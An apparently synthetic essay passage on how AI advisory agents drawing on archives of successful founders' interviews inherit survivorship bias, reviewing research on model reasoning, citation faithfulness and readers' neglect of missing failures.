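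*BAIT* (2026) asked models to identify features of news articles that could bias a reader. According to the reference answers, 11 of the 50 articles could trigger hindsight bias, but the models flagged only 7.5 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged fewer than two, although it was the best model at detecting four other biases. Models may also struggle to set aside what they know. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on the limits of asking a model to forecast as if it didn't know about later events. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble when they tried to ignore how a war had ended.

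Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, designed a test that separates knowing about a statistical error from avoiding it. The test covers 15 problems, including selection bias, and they wrote five versions of each question with progressively fewer hints. For one statistical trap, they name the trap and explain how to adjust for it in the easiest version, but ask only whether a treatment affects an outcome in the hardest. A founder's question to an agent resembles the hardest version.

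When the ten models in the study worked directly from the data, they had the most trouble with indirect effects and with judging whether a finding from one population applies to another. The founder faces the second problem too, because the archive describes one group of companies and the founder wants to know about another. Letting the models write and run code improved their scores on every type of problem.

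The study also shows that a familiar story can override data. Du and colleagues made up figures on the health effects of a drink and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the figures showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, so it ignored the label but got half the cases wrong. "Focus" also has a good reputation, and a model might judge it by that reputation even when given closure rates.

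### Using a sample well but ignoring where it came from

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) offers a theory of why models make such mistakes. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler had used the term "metacognitive myopia" for people who make good use of the information in front of them but are "naïve and almost blind regarding the history and validity" of it. On this theory, a model could summarize 50 founder interviews accurately and still wrongly treat the 50 as typical of all founders. Researchers call this error selection neglect when people make it.

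According to the theory, the mistake comes from two missing processes: monitoring, which means checking whether the information is good enough for the question, and control, which means acting on the result of that check, for example by discounting a source or correcting an inference. More computing power or a better summary wouldn't supply either process, because the mistake isn't in the calculation.

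Scholten and colleagues list five symptoms and consider three of them well documented: models absorb unreliable information as if it were true, give too much weight to repetition, and neglect base rates. The other two are predictions that still need testing. One is that models decide by frequency, as an agent would if it recommended focus because most of its guests did. The other is that models draw faulty conclusions from data with several levels, such as results for companies within industries.

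The theory is hard to refute because its symptoms are meant to describe language models as a class, so a model that handles repetition perfectly would count as ordinary variation. The theory also makes the strong claim that language models have no monitoring or control. An October 2026 experiment on double counting suggests that the best current models can take the source of evidence into account if someone tells them what it is.

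That experiment, from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), tested models on 2,976 problems, each about an unknown yes-or-no fact. Two sources supplied three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Depending on the problem, a source's three reports were independent, partly dependent or copies of one another. The prompt stated all the relevant probabilities, so each problem had one correct answer.

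If the odds start even, one report raises the probability of "yes" to 65%. Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds by 0.65/0.35 three times, giving about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. Three copies of one report leave the probability at 65%. At one level between these two cases, three agreeing reports from the same source count as much as 1.70 independent ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them a weight of 1.70, and their answers were nearly exact throughout. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, so from even odds it would have reached about 86% when the right answer was 65%. GPT-6 Luna moved too little from its starting probability. Telling the model to count each source only once, a common remedy, made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction.

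Given these results, poor arithmetic explains less of the problem in the best models, but interview archives don't include the probabilities that the prompts supplied. Two guests may both praise focus because they read the same book or shared an investor, and nobody records this. A model may also recognize clues to such a connection without acting on them, as in two other studies that Shao and colleagues cite. Even counting independent opinions perfectly wouldn't correct survivorship bias, since 50 founders who reached their views independently could still all be successful.

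### What persuades a model

If an archive contains both a founder's story and a warning about the odds, the model's answer depends on which influences it more. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether unlimited vacation time is good for employees, each with two web passages that disagreed. They counted how often the model's answer matched each passage.

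Relevance to the question had the most effect on which passage the models' answers agreed with. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question made the answers agree with a passage substantially more often. Features that people look for, such as scientific references, had little effect or made the passage slightly less persuasive. The models' ratings of which passages were convincing had little relation to which ones their answers agreed with.

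The models were from the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation and were told to use only the supplied text, so newer models without that restriction may do better. But the result matters for archives because the search has already selected passages by relevance. If the model also judges them by relevance, nothing in the process checks reliability. For example, a guest's story about dropping a second product matches the founder's question more closely than a table of company closures does, even if the table would be more useful.

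Quotations may also make a model more likely to use a passage. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that rewriting evidence to include statistics and quotations was highly effective in raising its rank in AI-powered search. A high rank means the model was more likely to use the evidence, but doesn't prove that it treated the evidence as true. Still, the finding could apply to both an archive of verbatim quotations and a table of closures, which contains statistics.

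Triedman and Shmatikov tested nine models on 107 disputed issues. They gave the models no arguments, a balanced set, three arguments on one side for every one on the other, or arguments for one side only. The arguments were human-written and came from authoritative sources. All nine models changed their stance on many issues in response, but on some issues even one-sided arguments had no effect or backfired. For example, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban moved Llama 3.1 8B toward supporting the ban.

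These were matters of opinion, so a change of stance wasn't necessarily a mistake. The loss of caution is more worrying. Without any arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. Supplying arguments, even balanced ones, made such refusals much rarer. A model that would have told the founder "it depends" might likewise take a position after reading a few interviews. Quotations can mislead a model even when each one is accurate. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that selected true statements can lead models to conclusions the statements don't support.

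### When the agent chooses what to read

An agent that runs several searches can make a one-sided sample worse. If the first guest it finds praises focus, it may search for more on focus and stop before reaching anyone who disagrees. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this using 200 questions from medical reviews and the full set of 3,169 relevant studies. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported. Two models searched for four rounds, and the researchers compared the average score of the studies the models read with the average for all available studies.

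The two averages differed by a mean of 0.17. Changing only the order of the search results, from opposing studies first to supporting studies first, moved the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. A report based on either search could still cite each of its studies correctly. Xiao and colleagues reduced both errors with a statistical correction that predicts the scores of unread studies and adjusts for how likely the agent was to open each study.

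The correction needs a list of the unread documents, and an interview archive has no such list for companies that closed. For evidence that an agent can't reach, the researchers give a range instead of a single figure. If m is the average score of the reachable evidence and ρ is the share that is out of reach, the true average lies between

(1 − ρ)m − ρ and (1 − ρ)m + ρ

Suppose every interview in an archive supports focus, so m = 1, but the archive covers only a tenth of the companies that tried it, so ρ = 0.9. The true average could then be anywhere from −0.8 to 1, which is almost the full range of possible values.

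### A direct test

The medical study comes closest to testing the agents described here, but it used research papers, including some with unfavorable results. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of an agent that gives advice from an archive of testimonials. Researchers could build one fairly easily with invented companies, because they would set the true success rates themselves.

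Suppose they create two worlds, each with 5,000 companies that sell either one product or several:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| One-product companies | 4,000, of which 200 succeed (5%) | 1,000, of which 200 succeed (20%) |
| Companies with several products | 1,000, of which 100 succeed (10%) | 4,000, of which 100 succeed (2.5%) |
| Interviews with all the successes | 200 one-product, 100 several | 200 one-product, 100 several |

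Selling one product is the worse choice in world A and a much better choice in world B, but the mix of successful companies is the same in both. If the interviews also read the same, an agent that has only those 300 interviews can't tell which world it is in.

The researchers would ask the agent the same question about one product under three conditions: with no archive, with the 300 successes, and with 300 interviews that include successes and failures in their true proportions. They would record what it recommends, how confident it is, and whether it mentions the missing companies without being asked.

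If the agent sees only successes, its recommendation would be right in one world and wrong in the other, so its confidence is more informative than its recommendation. An agent that says it is 90% sure one product is better would have an average squared error of (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2, or 0.41, across the two worlds, while an agent that says 50% would have an error of 0.25. Any confidence the agent gains from reading the interviews is unjustified, because they contain no information about which world the agent is in.

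The condition without an archive would show how the model answers from training alone. Running every condition twice, once with the real descriptions and once with the strategies renamed "type A" and "type B", would show how much of that answer comes from the good reputation of focus. The difference between the results with no archive and those with an archive of only successes would measure the effect of the retrieved interviews.

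Adding interviews with failed companies might not be enough. In either world, they would make up 282 of the 300 interviews in the mixed archive, so a search that returned five interviews would usually include four or five with failed companies, whichever strategy the founder asked about. An agent that read only those five might advise against both strategies. To get the right answer, it would have to count how many companies of each type succeeded, so the researchers should give it a tool to do this and record whether it does.

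After the agent gives its advice, the researchers could ask it whether anything was wrong with its evidence. If it recommended one product with 90% confidence and then explains survivorship bias correctly, it had information about the bias but didn't use it in its advice.

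## What does a citation establish?

An agent's answer may not show whether it allowed for the companies missing from its archive, but the founder can check its citations. Developers added citations because language models sometimes invent facts that read just like true ones. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, argue that models should name their sources, as students and journalists do. Readers could then check a claim quickly, and the person who first made it would get credit.

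Citation-based grounding requires an AI to base its answer on retrieved sources and to name or quote them. It works well against fabrication. If an agent makes up a remark by a famous founder and gives a timestamp, anyone can expose the fabrication by playing the recording.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets a standard for when a source backs up a system's statement. The system has to point to some part of a source, P, along with its statement, s. The statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s".

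In the paper's example, the source P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, because a listener can work out his age from the two dates. In a conversation, the system might say only "he was 25 years old", so the person applying the test first has to fill in who "he" was and what date the statement refers to.

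The invented guest from earlier, who dropped a second product with four months of cash left, said that focus saved the company. If an agent writes "focus saved the company" and cites the interview, the statement passes, because the test is whether it holds according to the interview. The agent doesn't have to add "according to the guest", so an answer that presents a guest's opinion as fact can do as well as one that presents it as an opinion. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source and the truth of the statement to other measures.

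### Scoring an answer

To score whole answers automatically, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use a model that judges whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation c counts as irrelevant to a sentence s if

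supports(c, s) = 0 and supports(all the other passages cited for s, s) = 1

The passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other passages support the sentence without that passage. If the cited passages together fail to support a sentence, all its citations score zero.

Here is an invented answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
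| The company sold two products in early 2019. | A, which states this | 1 | A: 1 |
| It dropped one and doubled its sales. | B, on dropping the product; C, on sales; D, on hiring | 1 | B: 1, C: 1, D: 0 |
| New companies should sell only one product. | E, in which the guest credits focus | 0 | E: 0 |

Recall is two out of three (67%) and precision is three out of five (60%). The agent could raise both to 100% by deleting the citation to D and changing the last sentence to "Focus saved the company". The answer would then be more faithful to the interview, but the founder would have no better evidence about whether to drop a product.

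Gao and colleagues found that a system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. They catch this by separately measuring whether the answer reads well and whether it is correct. But they can measure correctness only because their questions have reference answers, and no such answer exists for whether a particular company should bet everything on one product.

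### Supported but false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had already observed in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Their model, GopherCite, answered each question with a claim and a quotation from a web page. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared on the page, so the model couldn't invent them. Human raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations.

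The researchers then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The paper's abstract includes the caveat that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page that correctly gave the company's slogan, so the raters marked the answer plausible and supported, but untrue.

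A truthful answer would have been harder to support, because hardly anyone writes that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Menick and colleagues note the same difficulty with many negative and statistical claims. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would have to list every president's occupations.

Requiring a quote for every claim can keep base rates out of business advice. Suppose most companies that dropped their second product closed anyway. No single interviewee could establish this from personal experience, so an archive of interviews may contain no passage that supports it. An agent that must quote the archive can then repeat a success story but can't give the failure rate, even if it learned that rate in training.

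Menick and colleagues also warn that a quotation can be cherry-picked. They suggest a second agent that looks for evidence against the claim. In an archive of interviews with successful founders, that agent might find a guest who prefers several products, but it could still quote only successful founders.

### Did the model use the source?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have known the answer from training and then found a page that matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the citation correct in both cases but faithful only if the page influenced the answer. It calls the second case post-rationalization.

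Researchers had the model Command R+ answer questions from five passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage that didn't support the claim and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage. Both figures count only the cases in which the model repeated its original statement.

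Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with much smaller models and also ran it without planting anything. In one case, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon. Such switches occurred for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

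These rates may not apply to the large models behind commercial agents. The test also shows only that matching words can lead a model to cite a source, not where the answer came from. Shaier and colleagues accept a citation that doesn't reveal the model's reasons, as long as a person can use it to verify the answer. That standard is reasonable for a question like the capital of Germany, where one good page is enough to verify the answer.

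Relying on citations is less reasonable for advice, because three quotations can't settle whether a founder should drop a product. If the agent already favored focus because of its training and then found three guests who agreed, the founder could verify every quotation without examining anything that led to the recommendation.

### How accurate are the citations?

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters found that an average of 74.5% of the citations in early AI search engines supported the sentences they were attached to. Two years later, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

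*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports. Among the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims attached to them. More searching made this worse. Raising the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's score from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

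The scoring method may account for some of the errors. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover. Shorter answers may also be easier to support. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which about one in nine claims in the summaries lacked support from the cited sources. The studies used different tasks and definitions, so the figures don't show whether citations have improved since 2023.

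None of these studies tested an interview archive, where exact quotation should be easier because the collection is fixed and software can compare each quotation with the transcript word for word. The agent's own sentences around the quotations are harder to check.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines conclusions that have some support in the cited documents but are stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from those documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no exaggeration) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. About a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, as did about half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 85% of those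 by Gemini Deep Research.

The takeaway in Lenny for Claude's sample answer seems to overgeneralize by turning three guests' opinions into a rule. Comparing it with what the guests said could catch this if they had been more careful than the takeaway. But if a guest says on a podcast that focus always wins, an agent that repeats this hasn't exaggerated its source.

### What a careful set of rules leaves out

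OpenSkillIndex's *Lenny Podcast* reproduces a skill from the PM-pilot project. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, in this case answering questions about product management. The agent has to give a recommendation, back it with one to three quotations or insights from named guests, and explain what could go wrong. It must never invent a quotation, guest or episode number. If guests contradict each other, it has to present both views and describe the guests' backgrounds. On complex topics, it should ask two or three questions before advising.

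Each rule guards against a real error. The ban on invention protects the founder from fabricated authority, and the rule on disagreements makes it harder to present one guest's opinion as a consensus. An agent that asks questions first may learn that the founder's second product brings in half the revenue, which would make a story about dropping a second product much less relevant.

The rule on trade-offs comes closest to dealing with survivorship bias because it makes the agent mention failure, but it doesn't require the agent to find out how often failure happens. If the agent takes the trade-offs from the archive, they will be ones that the guests' companies survived.

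The agent also has to say when it can't find a relevant transcript. This would alert a founder who asked about a topic no guest had discussed, but it wouldn't help with a question about focus, because the agent would find plenty of transcripts on that. No rule requires the agent to check who is missing from the archive, so it could follow every rule and still base its recommendation entirely on companies that survived.

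### Six separate questions

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, list the ways a citation can fail: the source may not exist or be accessible, it may not support the claim, or it may be unreliable. For a quotation from a successful founder, reliability involves several questions that a citation check doesn't answer:

| Question | Does a citation check answer it? | What would help answer it |
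|---|---|---|
| Is the quote real? | Yes | The recording |
| Does it support the sentence? | Yes, if the checker also compares their scope | The full passage, with any conditions the guest attached |
| Is the speaker's account true? | No | Bank statements, or emails from the time |
| Did the practice cause the success? | No | A comparison with similar companies that didn't use it |
| Is the speaker typical? | No | A count of all the companies that tried it, including those that closed |
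| Does it apply to this user? | No | Facts about the user's own company |

A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next. The invented guest could remember everything correctly and have accurate bank statements, and still be the one founder in 20 for whom dropping a product worked.

Rating the sources would help only a little. Shaier and colleagues propose that software should judge a source's credibility, bias, publication date, current relevance, citation count, and whether its author is known. These checks could catch an outdated interview. But famous founders are widely quoted, so the checks for citation count and a known author would favor people who were already selected for their success.

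### The case for grounding

Sellers of these tools argue that grounding advice in sources keeps it from being generic. Development Corporate's *The AI Startup Advisor Built Entirely on Marc Andreessen’s Thinking* makes this case for an advisor that may use only the published work of Andreessen, a venture capitalist. It dismisses the advice of ordinary models as "statistical mush dressed up as strategic insight". The advisor must name the relevant essay before giving any analysis, and must say when Andreessen hasn't written about a subject.

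That admission is valuable, because an ordinary model might make up something plausible instead. Naming the essay also helps. According to the company, Andreessen holds that a great team in a bad market will fail. A founder who knows which essay this comes from can read the reasoning and look for exceptions.

But the company wants people to rely on the advisor for irreversible decisions, and a citation shows only that Andreessen holds the view. Replacing the internet with one person's essays makes the sample much narrower. It also rules out anything useful the model learned elsewhere, such as how often startups in a given market close.

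A better argument for grounding is that a visible source at least lets a reader notice the selection. An answer from training alone may also favor survivors, but the reader can't see whose experience went into it. When an agent names three guests, the reader can look them up, see that all three worked at successful companies, and wonder who was left out. The sample answer from Lenny for Claude names and quotes its three guests, and without that a reader couldn't object that all three lean toward free access.

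This is a good reason to prefer an answer with citations to the same answer without them. How much the citations help depends on whether readers use them to question the sample or just trust the answer more because it has them.

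## Do readers discount advice built on selected examples?

A founder who reads three quotations in favor of focus might allow for how they were selected, even though the agent didn't. Lifchits and colleagues give several reasons to hope so, since readers may know of companies that don't fit the story, notice the author's caveats, or read success stories for entertainment without acting on them. But Lifchits and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which one side's arguments swayed people in mock jury trials, even though they knew they had heard only that side.

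### Five founders and a bet

Lifchits and colleagues, whose appendix supplied the Bayes test described earlier, ran an experiment on how readers respond to selected examples. They told all participants that a "unicorn" is a start-up valued at over a billion dollars. One group then saw five unicorns, each listed with a founder who had graduated from college. Another group saw the same companies, each listed with a founder who had dropped out. A third group saw no examples. The two lists could name the same companies because each company had founders of both kinds. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek dropped out.

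The examples came with a warning that although some people believe graduates (or dropouts) are more likely to found a unicorn, not everyone agrees, and plenty of unicorns have founders of the other kind. Participants then answered questions to confirm that they understood how one-sided the examples were. Next, they bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate and a dropout, whom the researchers would draw from a representative database that excluded the five companies. Participants won a dollar if the founder they chose had started a unicorn.

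The researchers recruited 1,650 people and analyzed the 1,317 who passed all the checks on their understanding.

| | No examples | Five graduates | Five dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the graduate | 47% | 87% | 32% |
| Were at least "fairly confident" | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Gave a causal explanation for the bet | 66% | 49% | 32% |
| Share of those explanations that favored graduates | 49% | 85% | 38% |

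The bets of the two groups that saw examples differed by 55 percentage points, although both groups had seen the same companies and acknowledged that the examples were selected. Compared with seeing no examples, seeing graduates moved bets by 40 points, and seeing dropouts moved them by 15 in the opposite direction. The researchers had expected the dropouts to be more persuasive because they tended to be more famous. At Facebook, for instance, the dropout was Mark Zuckerberg and the graduate was Eduardo Saverin.

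People who had seen no examples were almost as confident as those who had, so it may be hard to judge from a reader's confidence how much evidence they have. Many participants invented reasons for their bets, though nobody had told them why education might matter. Some wrote that graduating takes persistence, and others that dropouts are more creative. Both ideas are plausible, and which one people gave depended strongly on the examples they happened to see. A founder who reads three quotations about focus could just as easily think of a reason why focus works, and then feel that the advice makes sense even without the quotations.

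The forced choice probably makes the effect look larger than it was. Participants couldn't answer that education makes no difference, and someone who leans slightly toward graduates places the same bet as someone who is certain. The researchers also scored confidence from −100 to 100, counting confidence in the graduate as positive and confidence in the dropout as negative. The average was 45 after graduate examples and −21 after dropout examples, so most people weren't near indifference. However, they gave these ratings after betting, and placing a bet may have made them feel surer.

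The bet also gave people little reason to think hard. The researchers set each founder's chance of success at one in 500, so either choice was worth a fifth of a cent on average. Someone with no opinion might have picked the kind of founder shown on the screen. In each group, about 3% or fewer of the written justifications included a comment that the experiment had seemed to call for a particular answer, but people may not notice or admit this. The sentence about what "some people believe" changed with the examples, so it could account for part of the difference.

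### Forgetting what isn't on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used a task with a correct answer so he could measure each person's error. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess. If fewer than three agreed, it also showed some that disagreed. Participants knew these rules.

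In one round, the first number was 150, so most people guessed high. The computer then showed them 110, 130 and 70. The four visible numbers average 115, but the two missing ones had to be below 100, where the average was 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 130 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 100. The median answer was 110, compared with 100 in a group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number.

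Enke measured how far each answer had moved from the correct estimate toward the average of the visible numbers:

neglect = (answer − correct estimate) / (visible average − correct estimate)

An answer of 110 in that round scores (110 − 100) / (115 − 100), or 0.67. The average score across rounds was about 0.5. About half of participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely, so the average doesn't show that most people made half the correction.

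Participants who ignored the missing numbers mostly seem to have forgotten about them. When Enke asked participants for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below, nearly 80% answered correctly, so most could do the arithmetic. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median neglect score from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. Practice didn't help, even when people learned the true average after each round.

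People were more likely to forget the missing numbers when the visible ones were more complicated. In one version, every number above 100 was 130. In another, the high numbers were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. The missing numbers in the rounds Enke compared were always 70, so they were equally easy to fill in, but neglect was higher by roughly a quarter of the full error when the visible numbers varied. Three founders' stories, with names, dates and sums of money, give a reader much more to think about than a few numbers do, so they may leave even less attention for the founders who are missing.

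### Learning from people who had reasons to invest

The founder would face another kind of selection even if podcasts interviewed failures. People who bet everything on one product usually had some reason to think it would work for them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied this problem with a game in which participants could invest €1 in a project. The project succeeded and paid €3.40 if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Each participant saw only one die before deciding whether to invest.

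If that die shows s, the chance of success is

P(success | s) = (s² − s) / 200

The investment breaks even at about a 29% chance of success. An 8 on the die gives a 28% chance and a 9 gives 36%, so an investor who cares only about average earnings should invest on a 9 or 10.

Participants knew how the dice determined success. They could also look at the results of earlier projects, including failures, but only projects that other people had chosen to invest in after seeing a different die. Suppose those people invested whenever their die showed 6 or more. Among the projects they chose, those where the participant's own die would have shown a 6 succeeded 30% of the time, but a new project with a 6 has only a 15% chance of success. The record makes a bad investment look slightly profitable because it leaves out the projects that other investors had good reason to reject.

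In the last five rounds, people who saw results for every project, whether or not anyone had invested, chose to invest for 28% of the possible die values. Those who saw only the chosen projects invested for about 36%. The figure rose to about 42% when one of the other investors was replaced by a computer that saw all three dice and invested only in successes. People thus did worse when they copied the results of better investors. A podcast guest may likewise have known that focus was a safe bet, for example because a large customer had already agreed to buy. A listener who makes the same bet without that customer faces worse odds.

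The bias disappeared when all the investors saw the same die. They still saw only projects that someone had invested in, but they could compare each new project with earlier ones that had looked the same to that investor. This gives founders who read interviews a reason to look for what the guest knew when deciding, although the guest may misremember it.

In a second, simpler experiment, people made one set of investment decisions online. They also chose between gambles with stated odds, once using the correct chances from the dice game and once using the inflated chances from the record of chosen projects. The researchers compared the three sets of choices to see which odds each person seemed to have in mind. Of 202 people in the main version, about 80% acted at least partly as if they believed the inflated odds, and only 3% made choices that exactly matched the correct odds.

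That comparison doesn't prove that the record misled all of them, because people also invested too much without a record. Barron and colleagues therefore ran another version in which projects needed a total of only 17 to succeed. In that version, people's choices were closer to correct without a record, but with one, about 79% again acted as if they believed inflated odds.

### When do people correct?

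In this experiment, Barron and colleagues tried leading questions meant to expose the error, and a table showing how many projects earlier investors had turned down or accepted. Neither made people less naive. Using two dice instead of three reduced the bias, but most of it remained.

Investors in real funds face a similar problem because companies advertise the funds that did best. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In their experiments, both novices and financial professionals treated such results as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. When the company was large and well known, a simple cue about the wider set of funds also corrected the error. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people understand selection but tend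 not to think about the cases outside the sample.

Their results and Enke's suggest that reminding readers of the missing cases is enough, but those of Barron and Lifchits suggest that it isn't. The difference may depend on what people can do once they remember those cases. Enke's participants could use 70 for each missing number. People looking at a fund advertisement could assume that the company's other funds had done worse, and discount accordingly. In the dice game, people who noticed the rejected projects still needed a harder calculation to find the chance of success. Participants in the betting experiment knew that the examples were one-sided but had to choose without figures for founders in general.

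These studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it is right, telling the founder that the archive contains only successes would help more if combined with the closure rate for companies with one product, which the founder could use in place of the missing interviews.

A familiar disclaimer may not work as a reminder. American regulators require fund advertisements that mention past returns to warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results". Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, found that people understood this warning but misapplied it, and still preferred funds with longer runs of rising returns. A stronger warning that directly challenged the belief that such runs continue had some success. Expecting a streak to continue is a different mistake from ignoring missing cases, but a "results may vary" line under an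 AI answer could fail in the same way.

### Do citations make readers more careful?

The selected examples in these experiments didn't come from an AI system. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust in AI answers. They had 303 people each ask ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant pages, while others got random links that the software had found for other people's questions.

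Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. The software found even the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answer, so participants' trust rose in response to pages the model hadn't used to write the answer.

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their detailed results support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. They report no test of whether the smaller increase could be due to chance. They also analyzed about 3,000 ratings as if each were independent, although each person supplied ten, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

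Participants checked citations, by moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address, for only about 10% of the answers that had them. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. More people checked when an answer had five citations than when it had one, so a longer list may prompt some scrutiny even if it doesn't raise trust further.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked the answers they already doubted, so this doesn't prove that checking made them more skeptical. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, statistically no different from trust in answers without citations. Finding an irrelevant link didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

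### From the experiments to the founder

None of these experiments combined selected testimonials with an AI adviser. They suggest that a few one-sided examples could sway even a founder who knows they are one-sided, and that citations could make the answer seem a little more trustworthy. They don't show how large either effect would be for a founder using an agent, or whether citations would make selected examples more persuasive.

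The effect on the founder could be stronger than in the betting experiment. Participants there saw only names, companies and education, and had to acknowledge the selection before betting, whereas an agent may present vivid quotations with a recommendation and no warning. But the effect could also be weaker, because the participants were choosing between two strangers for a possible dollar. A founder deciding whether to drop a product knows the company's customers and finances, has far more to lose, and can ask the agent who is missing from the archive.

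Researchers could measure the combined effect of selection and citation by giving founders the same AI recommendation in one of four forms. Half would read quotations chosen to favor one product, and half quotations from a representative set of companies. Within each half, only some would see names and timestamps with the quotations. If adding names and timestamps made the selected quotations change more decisions but not the representative ones, citations would be making the selection bias worse. The researchers should record what founders decide as well as how much they trust the answer, because someone can trust an answer and still not act on it.

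## What would make quoted advice less biased?

Since neither models nor readers reliably allow for missing failures, the people who build archives could try adding accounts of failure. Rachitsky's archive already has an hour-long episode on failure, which Lenny's Newsletter's *Failure* introduces as "our favorite stories of failure from 100+ podcast episodes". All seven speakers had therefore been guests on a show that invites successful people, and the show's makers chose their favorite stories.

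### Failures told by survivors

In the transcript from Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky introduces Katie Dill as head of design at Stripe, Paul Adams as chief product officer at Intercom, and Maggie Crowley as a vice president at Toast. Tom Conrad had worked at Pets.com and Quibi, two of the best-known failures in the technology industry, and was running another company by then.

Many of the stories end well. A month after Dill took over a ten-person design team at Airbnb, five of its members read her a list of their complaints. A few months later, the team had the best engagement scores in the company. Conrad's main lesson from Pets.com and Quibi is that "these things make you better" and that both jobs opened doors. That was true for Conrad, but a colleague who never found comparable work would tell it differently and is unlikely to be a guest. Rachitsky ends by suggesting that failure is often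 "exactly what you need to get to the next step", but an archive that includes only people who reached the next step can't support that claim.

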